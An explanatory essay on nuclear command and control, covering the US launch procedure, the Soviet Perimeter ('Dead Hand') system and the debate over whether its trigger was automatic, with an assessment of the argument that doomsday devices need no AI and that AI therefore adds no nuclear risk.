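# Military Safeguards Against AI-Enabled Doomsday Devices, and the Argument That Such Weapons Do Not Require AI

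## What a doomsday device is and how a nuclear launch is ordered

A doomsday device is a weapon or arsenal able to destroy civilisation, joined to a trigger that fires it without a new human decision. One fear about artificial intelligence (AI) is that it could become the trigger for a nuclear arsenal. People who think this fear is misplaced tend to argue either that militaries would never let a machine launch nuclear weapons, because they keep officers and procedures between a warning and a launch, or that AI would make no difference. The second group points out that the Soviet Union built a system for automated retaliation, Perimeter, with 1980s electronics. The replies address two separate questions, whether a doomsday device needs AI and whether AI makes a nuclear catastrophe more likely. A person can believe that such a device needs no AI and still expect AI to increase the danger.

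### The weapon and the trigger

The weapons half of a doomsday device already exists and requires no new invention. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the United States alone has nearly four thousand nuclear weapons in its stockpile. Blair (2007), a Princeton researcher who also campaigned for disarmament, wrote that hundreds of missiles carrying the equivalent of about 100,000 Hiroshima bombs could be launched within a very few minutes, though that figure is nearly twenty years old.

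A doomsday device differs from an ordinary arsenal in its trigger. In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a computer wired to a stockpile of hydrogen bombs and programmed to set them all off at the signal of an attack. The word "fresh" in the definition allows for devices less fully automatic than Kahn's. Leaders may have chosen years earlier to build the trigger, or hours earlier to switch it on, but the device still qualifies if it can then fire without anyone deciding again.

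Writers often use the term more loosely. Knight-Boyle calls the briefcase that accompanies the US president everywhere "a portable doomsday machine". In *On the Precipice*, a study of how the United States is modernising its nuclear command system, Hays (2026) denies that the system is a doomsday machine. Hays is right under the definition above, because although the arsenal is large enough, the briefcase does nothing until the president acts.

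The term "AI-enabled" is even looser and has at least three meanings. In the first, software concludes that an attack is under way and launches weapons itself. In the second, which is much closer to present practice, AI informs the people who decide by sorting satellite data, rating the credibility of a warning or modelling how an enemy might respond. Hays reports, for instance, that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI to pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. In the third, AI helps to design new weapons, which could make the device more destructive without changing its trigger. A rule that only people may order a launch would forbid the first use, permit the second and not affect the third.

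### How an American launch works

The United States is the example here because it has published more about its procedures than other nuclear powers. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress, notes that the president needs nobody's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The president acts through nuclear command and control, which is the system of people, sensors, communications and procedures through which nuclear weapons receive an order to fire or stay locked.

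*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes, minute by minute, what would happen if Russia launched missiles from its own territory and the president chose to fire back before they landed.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket plume and alerts warning teams |
| 4 | The teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
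| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his or her identity |
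| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room writes and transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, unlock their missiles and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | Submarines begin to launch |

Early warning relies on satellites, which detect heat, and five radar stations, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, which detect reflected radio waves. A fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor is unlikely to do so in the other, so the warning staff compare the two to reach the most credible assessment they can. In Blair's table, however, the president hears the options at about minute nine, before the radars report between minutes ten and fifteen. Hays thinks satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president, and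 Knight-Boyle points out that a president under this pressure could order a launch before the radars have added anything. Neither describes a rule that obliges the president to wait for the radar data.

The conference with the president begins as an emergency call about what is happening. Once a launch order looks imminent, it becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference" run by a duty officer at the Pentagon. Senior officials may not be on the line. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, wrote that in exercises and real incidents the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and that sometimes none of them joined, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. The briefcase, or "football", contains a book of prepared attack options that a former military aide likened to a breakfast menu. Planners can also draw up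 a new option during a crisis, but only a small one if time is short.

To give the order, the president reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code confirms the president's identity but does not itself launch any weapons. The war room then sends a message of roughly 150 characters that specifies the plan, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and a code that authenticates the order. Crews compare the authentication code with one in their own safes. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty, and the two officers in a crew turn their keys together to cast a "vote" for launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if the other six officers refused, as Knight-Boyle observes. A submarine launch reportedly requires four people to cooperate, including the captain. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after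 launch.

Many people take part in a launch, but they do different jobs. The crews check that an order is authentic, but they have no way to check whether it is wise or whether the warning behind it was true. If an attack seems to be on its way, the warning teams have to judge that in their first few minutes, and then the president does.

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. Blair's timeline allows about seven minutes, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say less than ten. Blair wrote in 2018 that in some high-threat situations the briefing might shrink to thirty seconds and the time for decision to six minutes or less. Lewis gives the lowest figure in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allowing two to three minutes at best once staff have worked out whether the alarm is false. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and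 Lewis instead calculate an upper limit from the missile's flight time. A Russian missile takes a little under thirty minutes to arrive, and the American launch procedure takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines, so at most eighteen to twenty-eight minutes remain for everything else, including detection. The estimates seem to differ mainly in how much of that time goes to assessment. All of them assume a missile fired from Russia. One fired from a submarine near the American coast could land in about fifteen minutes, before the president has given any order in Blair's timeline.

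If the president starts the process without any warning of attack, the technical steps are the same, but officers are not under time pressure and can ask why. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have wanted to know what was going on before he did anything else. Military law requires officers to refuse an illegal order.

### Retaliation and the fear of losing the chance

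The hurry comes from deterrence. A second strike is a country's nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack, and an enemy that expects one has no reason to strike first. But an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by decapitation, an attack that kills the country's leaders or cuts their links to their forces before they can order a reply. Every nuclear power that takes this possibility seriously needs a plan for it, and there are several options.

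A country under nuclear attack can launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect the attack but before the first warheads land. It can also ride out the attack and retaliate later, chiefly from submarines, which are hard to find. (Lewis uses "launch under attack" for firing before the warheads arrive, Hays for firing after the first have exploded.) The United States deliberately does not say whether it would launch on warning or wait. Blair thought the choice was less open than it looked. In 2007 he described the American and Russian decision processes as largely "quasi-automatic", a matter of going to war by checklist. In 2018 he quoted Lee Butler, a former head of US strategic forces, on arrangements that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" while the enemy's warheads were still in the air. The Congressional Research Service reports other analysts'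 reply that prompt launch is one option among several, that the president can always wait, and that no sensible leader would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a president may be free to wait while everyone in the room expects an order.

Predelegation gives subordinates permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. According to Blair, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority extensively to military commanders. Washington rolled the practice back at the end of the Cold War because it weakened civilian control. In a related British practice, each prime minister writes "letters of last resort" that tell submarine captains what to do if all communication with home is lost. Predelegation solves the problem of decapitation by relying on people instead of machinery, but it increases the number of people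 who can start a nuclear war.

Nuclear command systems also differ in what they do when part of the system breaks. A fail-safe design holds fire. Most American warheads, for example, have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that keep the weapon inert without the right code, so a dead communications line prevents a launch. In a fail-deadly design, loss of contact helps to trigger the launch. Perimeter has elements of this design. However, a dead line to the capital may mean that the capital has been destroyed or only that somebody has dug through a cable. Hays describes an "always/never rule", under which weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never otherwise. Fail-safe design puts "never" first, while fail-deadly design gives more weight to "always". The automatic trigger of a doomsday device is the extreme case of fail-deadly design.

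### Humans in the loop, and automation without AI

The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have all endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form, as the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) records. The usual phrase for this is "a human in the loop". Its meaning owes much to a directive on weapons in general, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), although the directive never mentions a loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the popular terms to the official ones:

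- Human in the loop: a "semi-autonomous" weapon, which engages only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by a human operator".
- Human on the loop: a "human-supervised" autonomous weapon, which chooses and attacks targets by itself but leaves operators "with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements".
- Human out of the loop: an autonomous weapon that, after somebody switches it on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".

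The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has since replaced the 2012 text, and the primer still gives these categories, which are American. Countries have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of a shared meaning as a current problem for the Pentagon too.

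The directive's wording needs some adjustment for nuclear weapons because it concerns who picks the target, whereas planners choose most nuclear targets long in advance and the decision that matters is whether to fire. For a nuclear launch, a human is in the loop if the weapon cannot be used unless a person authorises it, and only on the loop if the launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Having a human on the loop is a weak safeguard in a decapitating strike, the event such a system would exist for, because the strike may kill the supervisors and their silence would look the same as consent.

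The Congressional Research Service points out that these definitions depend on what the human does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A landmine, which the directive does not cover, needs no computer, because its victim sets it off by stepping on a pressure plate.

Automation means that a machine carries out a task by itself, which it can do by following rules an engineer wrote. For example, a rule might tell the machine to transmit the launch order if the link to the capital is dead and sensors report nuclear explosions. A person can read this rule and work out beforehand what the machine will do in any combination of circumstances, though the sensors may be wrong. AI, as the term is used here, means a system that engineers train on many examples, and no line of its program states the rule it ends up applying.

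Nuclear forces relied on automation that followed written rules long before modern AI. Hays traces it to the 1950s, when an American air-defence network called SAGE used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. The early-warning radars that followed filtered cluttered signals automatically because the job was too hard for unaided operators. By the 1970s, satellites automatically recognised infrared signatures to tell missile plumes from background heat. Hays calls this technique a precursor of pattern recognition, so the line between such automation and AI is not perfectly sharp. But he considers today's systems to be of a different order in speed and scope, and thinks it is much harder to judge what role they could safely have.

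## The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, is the most famous case of nuclear automation that follows written rules. The Soviet Union designed it to get a launch order to its missiles even if an American attack had killed the people authorized to give one. Former Soviet officials and outside researchers largely agree about the rockets that would carry the order, but they disagree about whether a person has to decide to launch those rockets. Perimeter counts as a doomsday device only if launching them requires no human decision.

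### Why the Soviet Union built it

In the second half of the 1960s, rival Soviet missile designers fought over strategy in a dispute known as the "small civil war". According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, a government commission ended it by recommending that the Soviet Union ride out a nuclear attack and then retaliate. Planners considered launch on warning but rejected it, partly because of geography. The Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward, so it would have detected incoming missiles too late to give its leaders several minutes to decide, and satellites would not have helped much.

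Silos that survive an attack are useless if the order to fire cannot reach them. A system called Signal, begun in 1967, let headquarters send any of thirty prepared orders to the missile units, but someone there still had to send them. According to Missilery.info's *Command Missile System (15P011) Perimeter System (15E601) with 15A11 missile*, the idea of a command rocket came from a worry in the early 1970s that an enemy might jam the links between the missiles and the General Staff, the highest body in the Soviet military. A command rocket carries a powerful radio transmitter and broadcasts launch orders as it flies. The Ministry of Defence ordered its development in 1974.

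Most accounts give a different reason for Perimeter, the fear of decapitation by accurate missiles fired from submarines. Earlier American submarine missiles were too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city. The Trident missiles that replaced them could threaten command posts and silos, and a submarine close to the coast might give Moscow only a few minutes' warning. But most of the accurate missiles arrived in the 1980s, well after work on the command rocket had begun, so they better explain why the Soviet Union continued with Perimeter than why it started.

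The American Pershing II missiles in Europe added to the same fear. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study that the contractor BDM prepared for the Pentagon, includes interviews with former Soviet officials. One of them, Vitaly Katayev, had advised the head of the Communist Party's defence-industry department. He argued that the missiles could only have been aimed at the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. His department regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept somebody on duty every night.

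Engineers flight-tested the command rocket seven times between 1979 and 1986. Six tests succeeded and one partly succeeded. Perimeter entered service in January 1985, before the tests had finished.

### How it works

The usual description of Perimeter's logic comes from Valery Yarynich, who helped build the system and was a colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces, the branch that operates Russia's land-based missiles. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action* reported that he spoke at length to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. Thompson explained the logic in *Wired* in 2009.

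Perimeter normally lies dormant, and a high official has to switch it on in a crisis. Podvig describes what is probably the same act, or part of it. In peacetime the command system physically cannot carry out a launch order. To enable it, the country's leaders must agree on a "preliminary command" in a conference call and send it from their nuclear briefcases. The call probably has to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The preliminary command is not a launch order, so leaders might be fairly willing to give it. It also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch later if certain conditions hold.

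Once switched on, the system monitors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Witnesses give slightly different lists, but together they mention sensors for ground tremors, light, radiation and air pressure. Such sensors are well attested, at least as part of the design. Almost everything else about them is conjecture, including where they are, how strong a signal must be and how many sensors must register it. Some writers also believe that Perimeter monitors military radio traffic, or can detect whether people in the command posts are still alive, but they have no reliable evidence for either.

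If the sensors indicate an explosion, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If any link still works and no further sign of attack appears for a time, which Thompson put at between fifteen minutes and an hour, the system shuts itself down on the assumption that someone with authority is alive. If the links are dead, it bypasses the normal chain of command and passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a book about the system, described the bunker in an interview carried by Daily Kos (2009). He said that three or four officers sat inside a concrete globe deep underground near Moscow, with a checklist. They could launch the command rockets if they confirmed that the switch was on, that they had lost all contact with the leadership, and that instruments showed nuclear strikes.

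The rockets are the best-documented component, because American intelligence tracked a test of one. On 13 November 1984 the Soviet Union fired two long-range missiles forty minutes apart. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the exercise from interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent what Blair calls a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. It contained part of the code that unlocks the missiles, which let the station act without further instructions. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. When the rocket came within radio range of Kazakhstan, it relayed the order to a combat missile there, which launched from its silo towards a test area in Kamchatka.

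In a war, several command rockets would cross the Soviet missile fields on flights of about thirty minutes and signal the missiles below directly. Crews at the silos would not need to do anything.

Accounts differ on who can activate the system. Podvig holds that the preliminary command always needs the authority of the national leadership. Blair wrote that the military had custody of every code it needed for an all-out attack, whatever the formal rules were. If Blair was right, the requirement for political approval depended on military discipline rather than technical locks.

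### Whether a person has to decide

Some of the disagreement about automation arises because Perimeter could be automatic at several points. In every account, the missiles launch on a signal from the command rockets, without help from local crews. Whether the command rockets can launch without a human decision is a separate question. In a discussion beneath *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a Russian Nuclear Forces Project post on the website he runs, Podvig accused Blair of confusing these two kinds of automation. The table compares what the main witnesses and researchers claimed about the launch of the command rockets.

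| Who | Position | Claim about full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, December 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | It exists. Sensors launch the rockets and nobody has to push a button, but the system is on only in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich, December 1992 | Former adviser to the chiefs of the General Staff | The rockets exist. The military considered automatic triggering and rejected it as too dangerous |
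| Vitaly Katayev, 1993 | Former adviser in the party's defence-industry department | Sensors triggered the system, which was operational by the early 1980s, but people had to activate it in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov, September 1993 | Former deputy director of a missile research institute | He and his staff designed the sensor trigger, but the head of the General Staff turned it down |
| Blair, 1993 | American researcher | A small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest is automatic |
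| Valery Yarynich, 2009 | Former colonel who worked on Perimeter | The machine checks the conditions, then hands authority to people in a bunker |
| David Hoffman, 2009 | American journalist | The Soviet Union drew up plans for full automation and dropped them. Duty officers decide |
| Podvig, 2006 and 2025 | Analyst of Russian nuclear forces | The command system has never worked in a fully automatic mode, but how much freedom the crew has is unknown |

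The first four men gave their accounts to John Hines, who led the BDM study. Korobushin told him that "right now" Russia had a system that would launch all its remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre were gone. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, Korobushin answered that the system was not switched on. His answer suggests that an earthquake would not trigger a launch in normal times, but leaves open whether one could during a crisis.

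Danilevich spoke to Hines four days later and was less clear. At first he described a rocket that launched after a massive strike and gave the signal for "automatic use" of the surviving weapons. When Hines mentioned that somebody had to push a button to launch the rocket in the similar American system, Danilevich appeared to agree that the Soviet one worked the same way. He was clearer about a trigger with no human involved. The Soviet side had explored such systems but "considered them too dangerous and unreliable and halted their development", according to the study quoted in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). Danilevich was worried about an accidental nuclear war. He also thought that better warning and faster missiles had removed the need for such a trigger, since there was now time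 to gather a group of decision-makers.

Surikov gave the most specific account. His design used seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. He presented it to the director of his institute and to Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary in charge of military industry, and both approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, then rejected it on the advice of a general he trusted, Korobushin. Nine months before Surikov gave this account, Korobushin had told Hines that the system existed.

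Hines and colleagues did not resolve the contradiction. Korobushin may have been describing the command rockets, which did exist, and exaggerating what their trigger could do. He may have wanted an American visitor to believe that retaliation was certain. Danilevich admitted to Hines that Soviet officers had publicly threatened, as propaganda, a full nuclear response to a single American weapon, when the leaders would have met to discuss what to do. The military may also have adopted a rival design without Surikov's knowledge after rejecting his.

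Katayev's support for Korobushin is weaker evidence than it seems. Hines tried to interview officials separately so they would not influence one another, but he spoke with Korobushin in Katayev's office, and Katayev joined in. Danilevich's denial also comes from the transcript of a taped interview, while the accounts of Korobushin and Surikov come from notes, which the study ranks lower.

A document from 1985 is stronger evidence than any of these memories. In an internal paper that year, Oleg Belyakov, the head of the party's military-industry department, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received adequate attention, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's translation. Leaders would have activated the system in a crisis and notified the adversary that they had done so. Perimeter entered service the same year, and Katayev apparently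 advised Belyakov's department. If a fully automatic system had been working since the early 1980s, Belyakov would have had no reason to ask for one.

The Soviet Union probably built the rockets and considered a fully automatic trigger, but never put that trigger into operation. By 2007, Blair himself was calling the system "semi-automatic." Burr and Savranskaya point to a minority view in Steven Zaloga's 2002 history of the Soviet nuclear forces, that Perimeter became operational with an automatic trigger. If the majority is right, Perimeter falls just short of being a doomsday device because it still requires a fresh human decision. The design that Akhromeyev rejected would have fully met the definition.

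It is less certain how free that decision would be. Blair's phrase "mechanical procedures" suggests technicians who keep the equipment running, while Hoffman describes officers with the power to choose. Podvig concludes that somebody in the chain of command would still have to assess the situation, but leaves open how much autonomy the operators of the reserve command post would have.

### Whether Perimeter lets leaders wait

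Yarynich argued that Perimeter made nuclear war by mistake less likely. A leader warned of incoming missiles could switch the system on and wait, rather than choose between launching on warning and risking being killed before ordering retaliation. If the alarm was false, there would be no explosions and the system would do nothing, but retaliation would still follow a real attack even if everyone in the Kremlin was dead.

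A 1972 exercise helps explain why a Soviet leader might have wanted this system. Burr and Savranskaya retell a general's recollection that Leonid Brezhnev, the party's general secretary, heard during the exercise that a hypothetical American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When asked to push a button in reply, Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?"

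Evidence about Soviet procedure supports Yarynich. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) published handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked for the government's Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Khromov wrote that leaders would use the minutes between warning and impact to prepare a response, and that an order to retaliate could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig infers that this procedure considerably reduced the pressure on leaders, because they did not have to make an irreversible decision until they knew the attack was real.

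Other insiders described a different posture. Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines and colleagues that the main objective was to be able to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. By his account, radar would confirm the attack about fourteen minutes before the first warheads landed, and Moscow could then deliver an order to every launch site in thirteen seconds. The leadership could therefore deliberate for more than ten minutes and still fire in time. Surikov said that the real Soviet plan was to strike first, because well-informed leaders did not believe their forces could survive an attack. Podvig accepts that launch on warning was technically possible but thinks it would have been extremely risky. Perimeter therefore gave leaders a reason to wait but did not require them to do so.

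The strength of that reason depends on what the leaders hoped to save. Perimeter protects the order to launch, but not the missiles that would receive it. One Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an American attack, and that the survivors could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A leader who considers 80 targets enough can wait, but one who wants to use most of the arsenal, or to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons, still has a motive to fire before the warheads arrive. Yarynich's argument therefore fits the Soviet Union, which aimed at certain retaliation against a fairly small number of targets, better than it would fit a country with more ambitious war plans.

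Somebody also has to activate the system in time. If the leaders need a conference call to do this, a surprise attack from nearby submarines might kill them before they finish. Perimeter therefore works better when an attack follows a period of tension than against the sudden strike that supposedly inspired it. Leaders could solve this problem by switching it on early in a crisis and leaving it on, but that would lengthen the time during which a fault could lead to a launch. Blair thought it impossible to know the risk of an accidental launch, but was sure that the risk rises in a crisis.

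Perimeter's net effect therefore depends on what the leaders would do without it. The system could prevent a catastrophe if they would otherwise launch on a false alarm. But if they would wait for explosions anyway, as Khromov's notes suggest, it adds a small risk of accident and removes very little risk in return. Yarynich could fairly reply that they might be willing to wait only because they knew that retaliation would still follow if they were killed. Evidence of a real alarm in which a leader activated Perimeter and waited would help to settle the matter, but no public account describes one.

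Perimeter's secrecy does only limited harm to Yarynich's argument, because a system that is too secret to deter an enemy can still calm the leaders who own it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the title character points out that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owner keeps it secret. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter so secret that James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, reacted to Thompson's account with "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", ABC News reported. At least one official, Belyakov, wanted the system to deter as well, and proposed notifying the adversary.

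### The crew, and how a mistake could happen

According to Hoffman, the Soviet Union kept people in the bunker because full automation seemed too risky. Those officers would have less information than almost anyone else in a nuclear command system, since they would act only after losing contact with everyone who could explain what was happening. The machine would already have checked two of the three items on their checklist, the dead communication lines and the instrument readings. The officers might notice that the readings look odd, or that no crisis had seemed serious enough for an attack. Otherwise, the main safeguard they would add is their reluctance to launch.

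That reluctance could be considerable. Yarynich doubted that he would have launched had he been on duty. By the time a crew had to decide, deterrence would have failed, and firing the missiles would kill millions of people without saving anybody at home. However, Yarynich was a retired colonel reflecting in peacetime, and a serving officer trained to follow a checklist might act differently, so his doubt is weak evidence about what a real crew would do. If crews did tend to refuse, they would prevent intended launches as well as mistaken ones, which would undermine the guarantee of retaliation that Perimeter exists to provide.

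A simple calculation shows how much protection the crew might add. The numbers are invented, because nobody outside the Russian military knows the real ones. Suppose that each time leaders activate Perimeter, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors wrongly indicate an attack. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all the links to the General Staff, and that the crew would launch half the time if both happened. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, the risk of a mistaken launch per activation is

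1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 5 in 10 million.

The failures may well have a common cause, though. One event could both set off the sensors and cut the lines. If the links fail in 1 of every 10 cases in which the sensors are wrong, the risk is

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 5 in 100,000,

which is a hundred times higher. Nothing about the sensors or the crew has changed. The second figure in the multiplication has to be the chance that the links fail given that the sensors have already failed, and that can be far higher than the chance of losing the links on an average day.

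| Case | Sensors wrong | Links fail as well | Crew launches | Risk per activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated failures | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 5 in 10 million |
| Shared cause | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Shared cause, persuaded crew | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 9 in 100,000 |
| Shared cause, no crew | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | Automatic | 10 in 100,000 |

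On these assumptions, a crew that launches half the time only halves the risk. To cancel out the effect of a shared cause, it would have to launch in just 1 of every 200 such cases. The crew's decision also depends on the other failures. Officers who see alarming instruments and hear nothing from Moscow will find an attack easier to believe, so the third case may be more realistic than the second. The risk also accumulates, so twenty activations at 5 in 100,000 each would give a total risk of about 1 in 1,000.

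The most worrying shared cause is a real nuclear explosion that does not mean war. If a single weapon went off by accident near Moscow, or another country or a terrorist group set one off there, the sensors would detect a real flash, tremor, radiation and pressure. Using several kinds of sensor protects against a faulty instrument, but not against a wrong conclusion drawn from accurate readings. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to one detonation if they thought it was accidental. If that detonation had killed them, the choice would have fallen to the people in the bunker. Danilevich spoke of seismic activity that indicated a "massive" strike, so the designers may have set a threshold high enough to exclude single explosions, but nobody has confirmed what it was.

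Khromov told Podvig that the Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That standard may not cover the failure that matters most here, because a crew that fired on false readings after leaders had properly activated the system would be acting with authorisation. A RAND report in the Russia Matters collection lists a mistaken indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three ways an accidental nuclear launch might occur.

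### Perimeter since the Cold War

Russia kept Perimeter after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993 Blair wrote that Russia was still spending heavily to modernise the system and keep it on alert. In 2003 he reported that the radio stations near Moscow had become vulnerable, but that a command post at Kosvinsky, in the Ural Mountains, had restored Russia's confidence that it could retaliate. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that the system was still in place, though at a lower level of alert. Hoffman argued in his 2009 book that Russia would be wise to disconnect it.

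In December 2011, Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed to the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter was operational. In 2018, Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, warned that it might become ineffective if the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. New American missiles near Russia could destroy so much of Russia's arsenal in a first strike that the command rockets would have little left to launch. The treaty ended in 2019.

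Russia's published doctrine has also moved towards launch on warning. The 2020 version reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if Russia received reliable data about a ballistic missile attack, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, and that the basic procedures have probably not changed, because the geography has not. If he is wrong and Russian leaders now plan to fire on warning, Yarynich's argument that Perimeter allows them to wait is much weaker.

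In the summer of 2025, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev mentioned the system by its nickname, Dead Hand, on social media during a public quarrel with Donald Trump. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response, without saying whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. Medvedev's remark showed that the name alone can serve as a threat, forty years after the Soviet Union secretly put the system into service, but he revealed nothing about its condition, how it works, or whether anyone had switched it on.

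In late December 2025 Podvig reported that only one of the satellites that would give Russian leaders their first warning of an attack appeared to be working, though he suggested in a later post that the satellites "may not be dead yet". With fewer satellites, leaders would have less time to activate Perimeter before an attack landed, and more reason to switch it on early in a crisis.

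## The argument that doomsday weapons do not require AI

Perimeter is the best-known evidence for a broader argument that fears about AI and doomsday weapons are misplaced. The argument has four steps:

1. Nuclear arsenals able to destroy civilisation have existed for decades, and people built them without AI.
2. The trigger for such an arsenal can be a few fixed rules.
3. Therefore, a doomsday device does not need AI.
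4. Therefore, AI does not add to the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

Step 3 follows from the first two. If engineers can make both the weapon and the trigger without AI, they can connect them without AI. Perimeter probably leaves the last decision to a crew, but this doesn't weaken the argument, because according to Surikov, Soviet engineers had designed sensors to replace that crew and the military rejected the design.

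Step 4 does not follow from the earlier steps. If a catastrophe is possible without AI, that only means its probability without AI is above zero. Step 4 compares that probability with the probability once militaries use AI, which the earlier steps don't address. Smoking isn't necessary for lung cancer, since people who have never smoked get it, but smoking still makes it far more likely. If the risk of nuclear catastrophe without AI were 1 in 1,000 a year, AI might double or halve it, and the existence of Perimeter would be consistent with either.

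Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. He wrote in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that "we humans don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves", but also recommended investing in AI safety research.

A more careful defense of the claim that AI adds no risk is that either nuclear superpower could have built a doomsday device by the 1980s, but neither did, if most accounts of Perimeter are right. They had the technology, so they must not have wanted one. AI improves the technology, which was never the obstacle, so it should make no difference. Whether this argument works depends on why governments did not want such a device.

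### Kahn's machine and why he rejected it

Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND, described a doomsday machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which Air Force Magazine excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He asked readers to suppose that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. It might sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors around the country. The computer would set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, so its program would need to do little more than count explosions.

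Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable (Wohlstetter 2010, *Herman Kahn*). He thought his machine did very well at deterring. Apart from "coding errors", which he called an important technical consideration, it seemed the ideal way to prevent a direct attack. In a fuller version of the passage, in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, he also credited it with minimising accidents and miscalculations.

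Kahn had two objections to the machine on grounds of control. First, if deterrence broke down, it would kill too many people, and too automatically, with no chance for anyone to intervene. Second, he rejected the machine even when he imagined removing the computer and giving the country's leaders reliable control, because he did not believe that the United States or NATO would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. A more capable computer might weaken the first objection, but it would not address the second.

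Kahn expected most decision-makers to accept a large risk of surprise attack, or concessions close to surrender, rather than build a doomsday machine. He had once worried that "some colonel" would hear of the idea and order one, but he found that senior officers thought it looked unprofessional and that senior civilians liked it even less. Some scientists and engineers were interested, which disturbed him. He was reassured that the price was high enough to guarantee close scrutiny.

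He also gave a reason that applied only to the two superpowers. Both had a great deal to lose and were fairly content to avoid excessive risks. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage Wohlstetter quotes, Kahn warned that other countries might one day have advanced weapons and yet be "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all".

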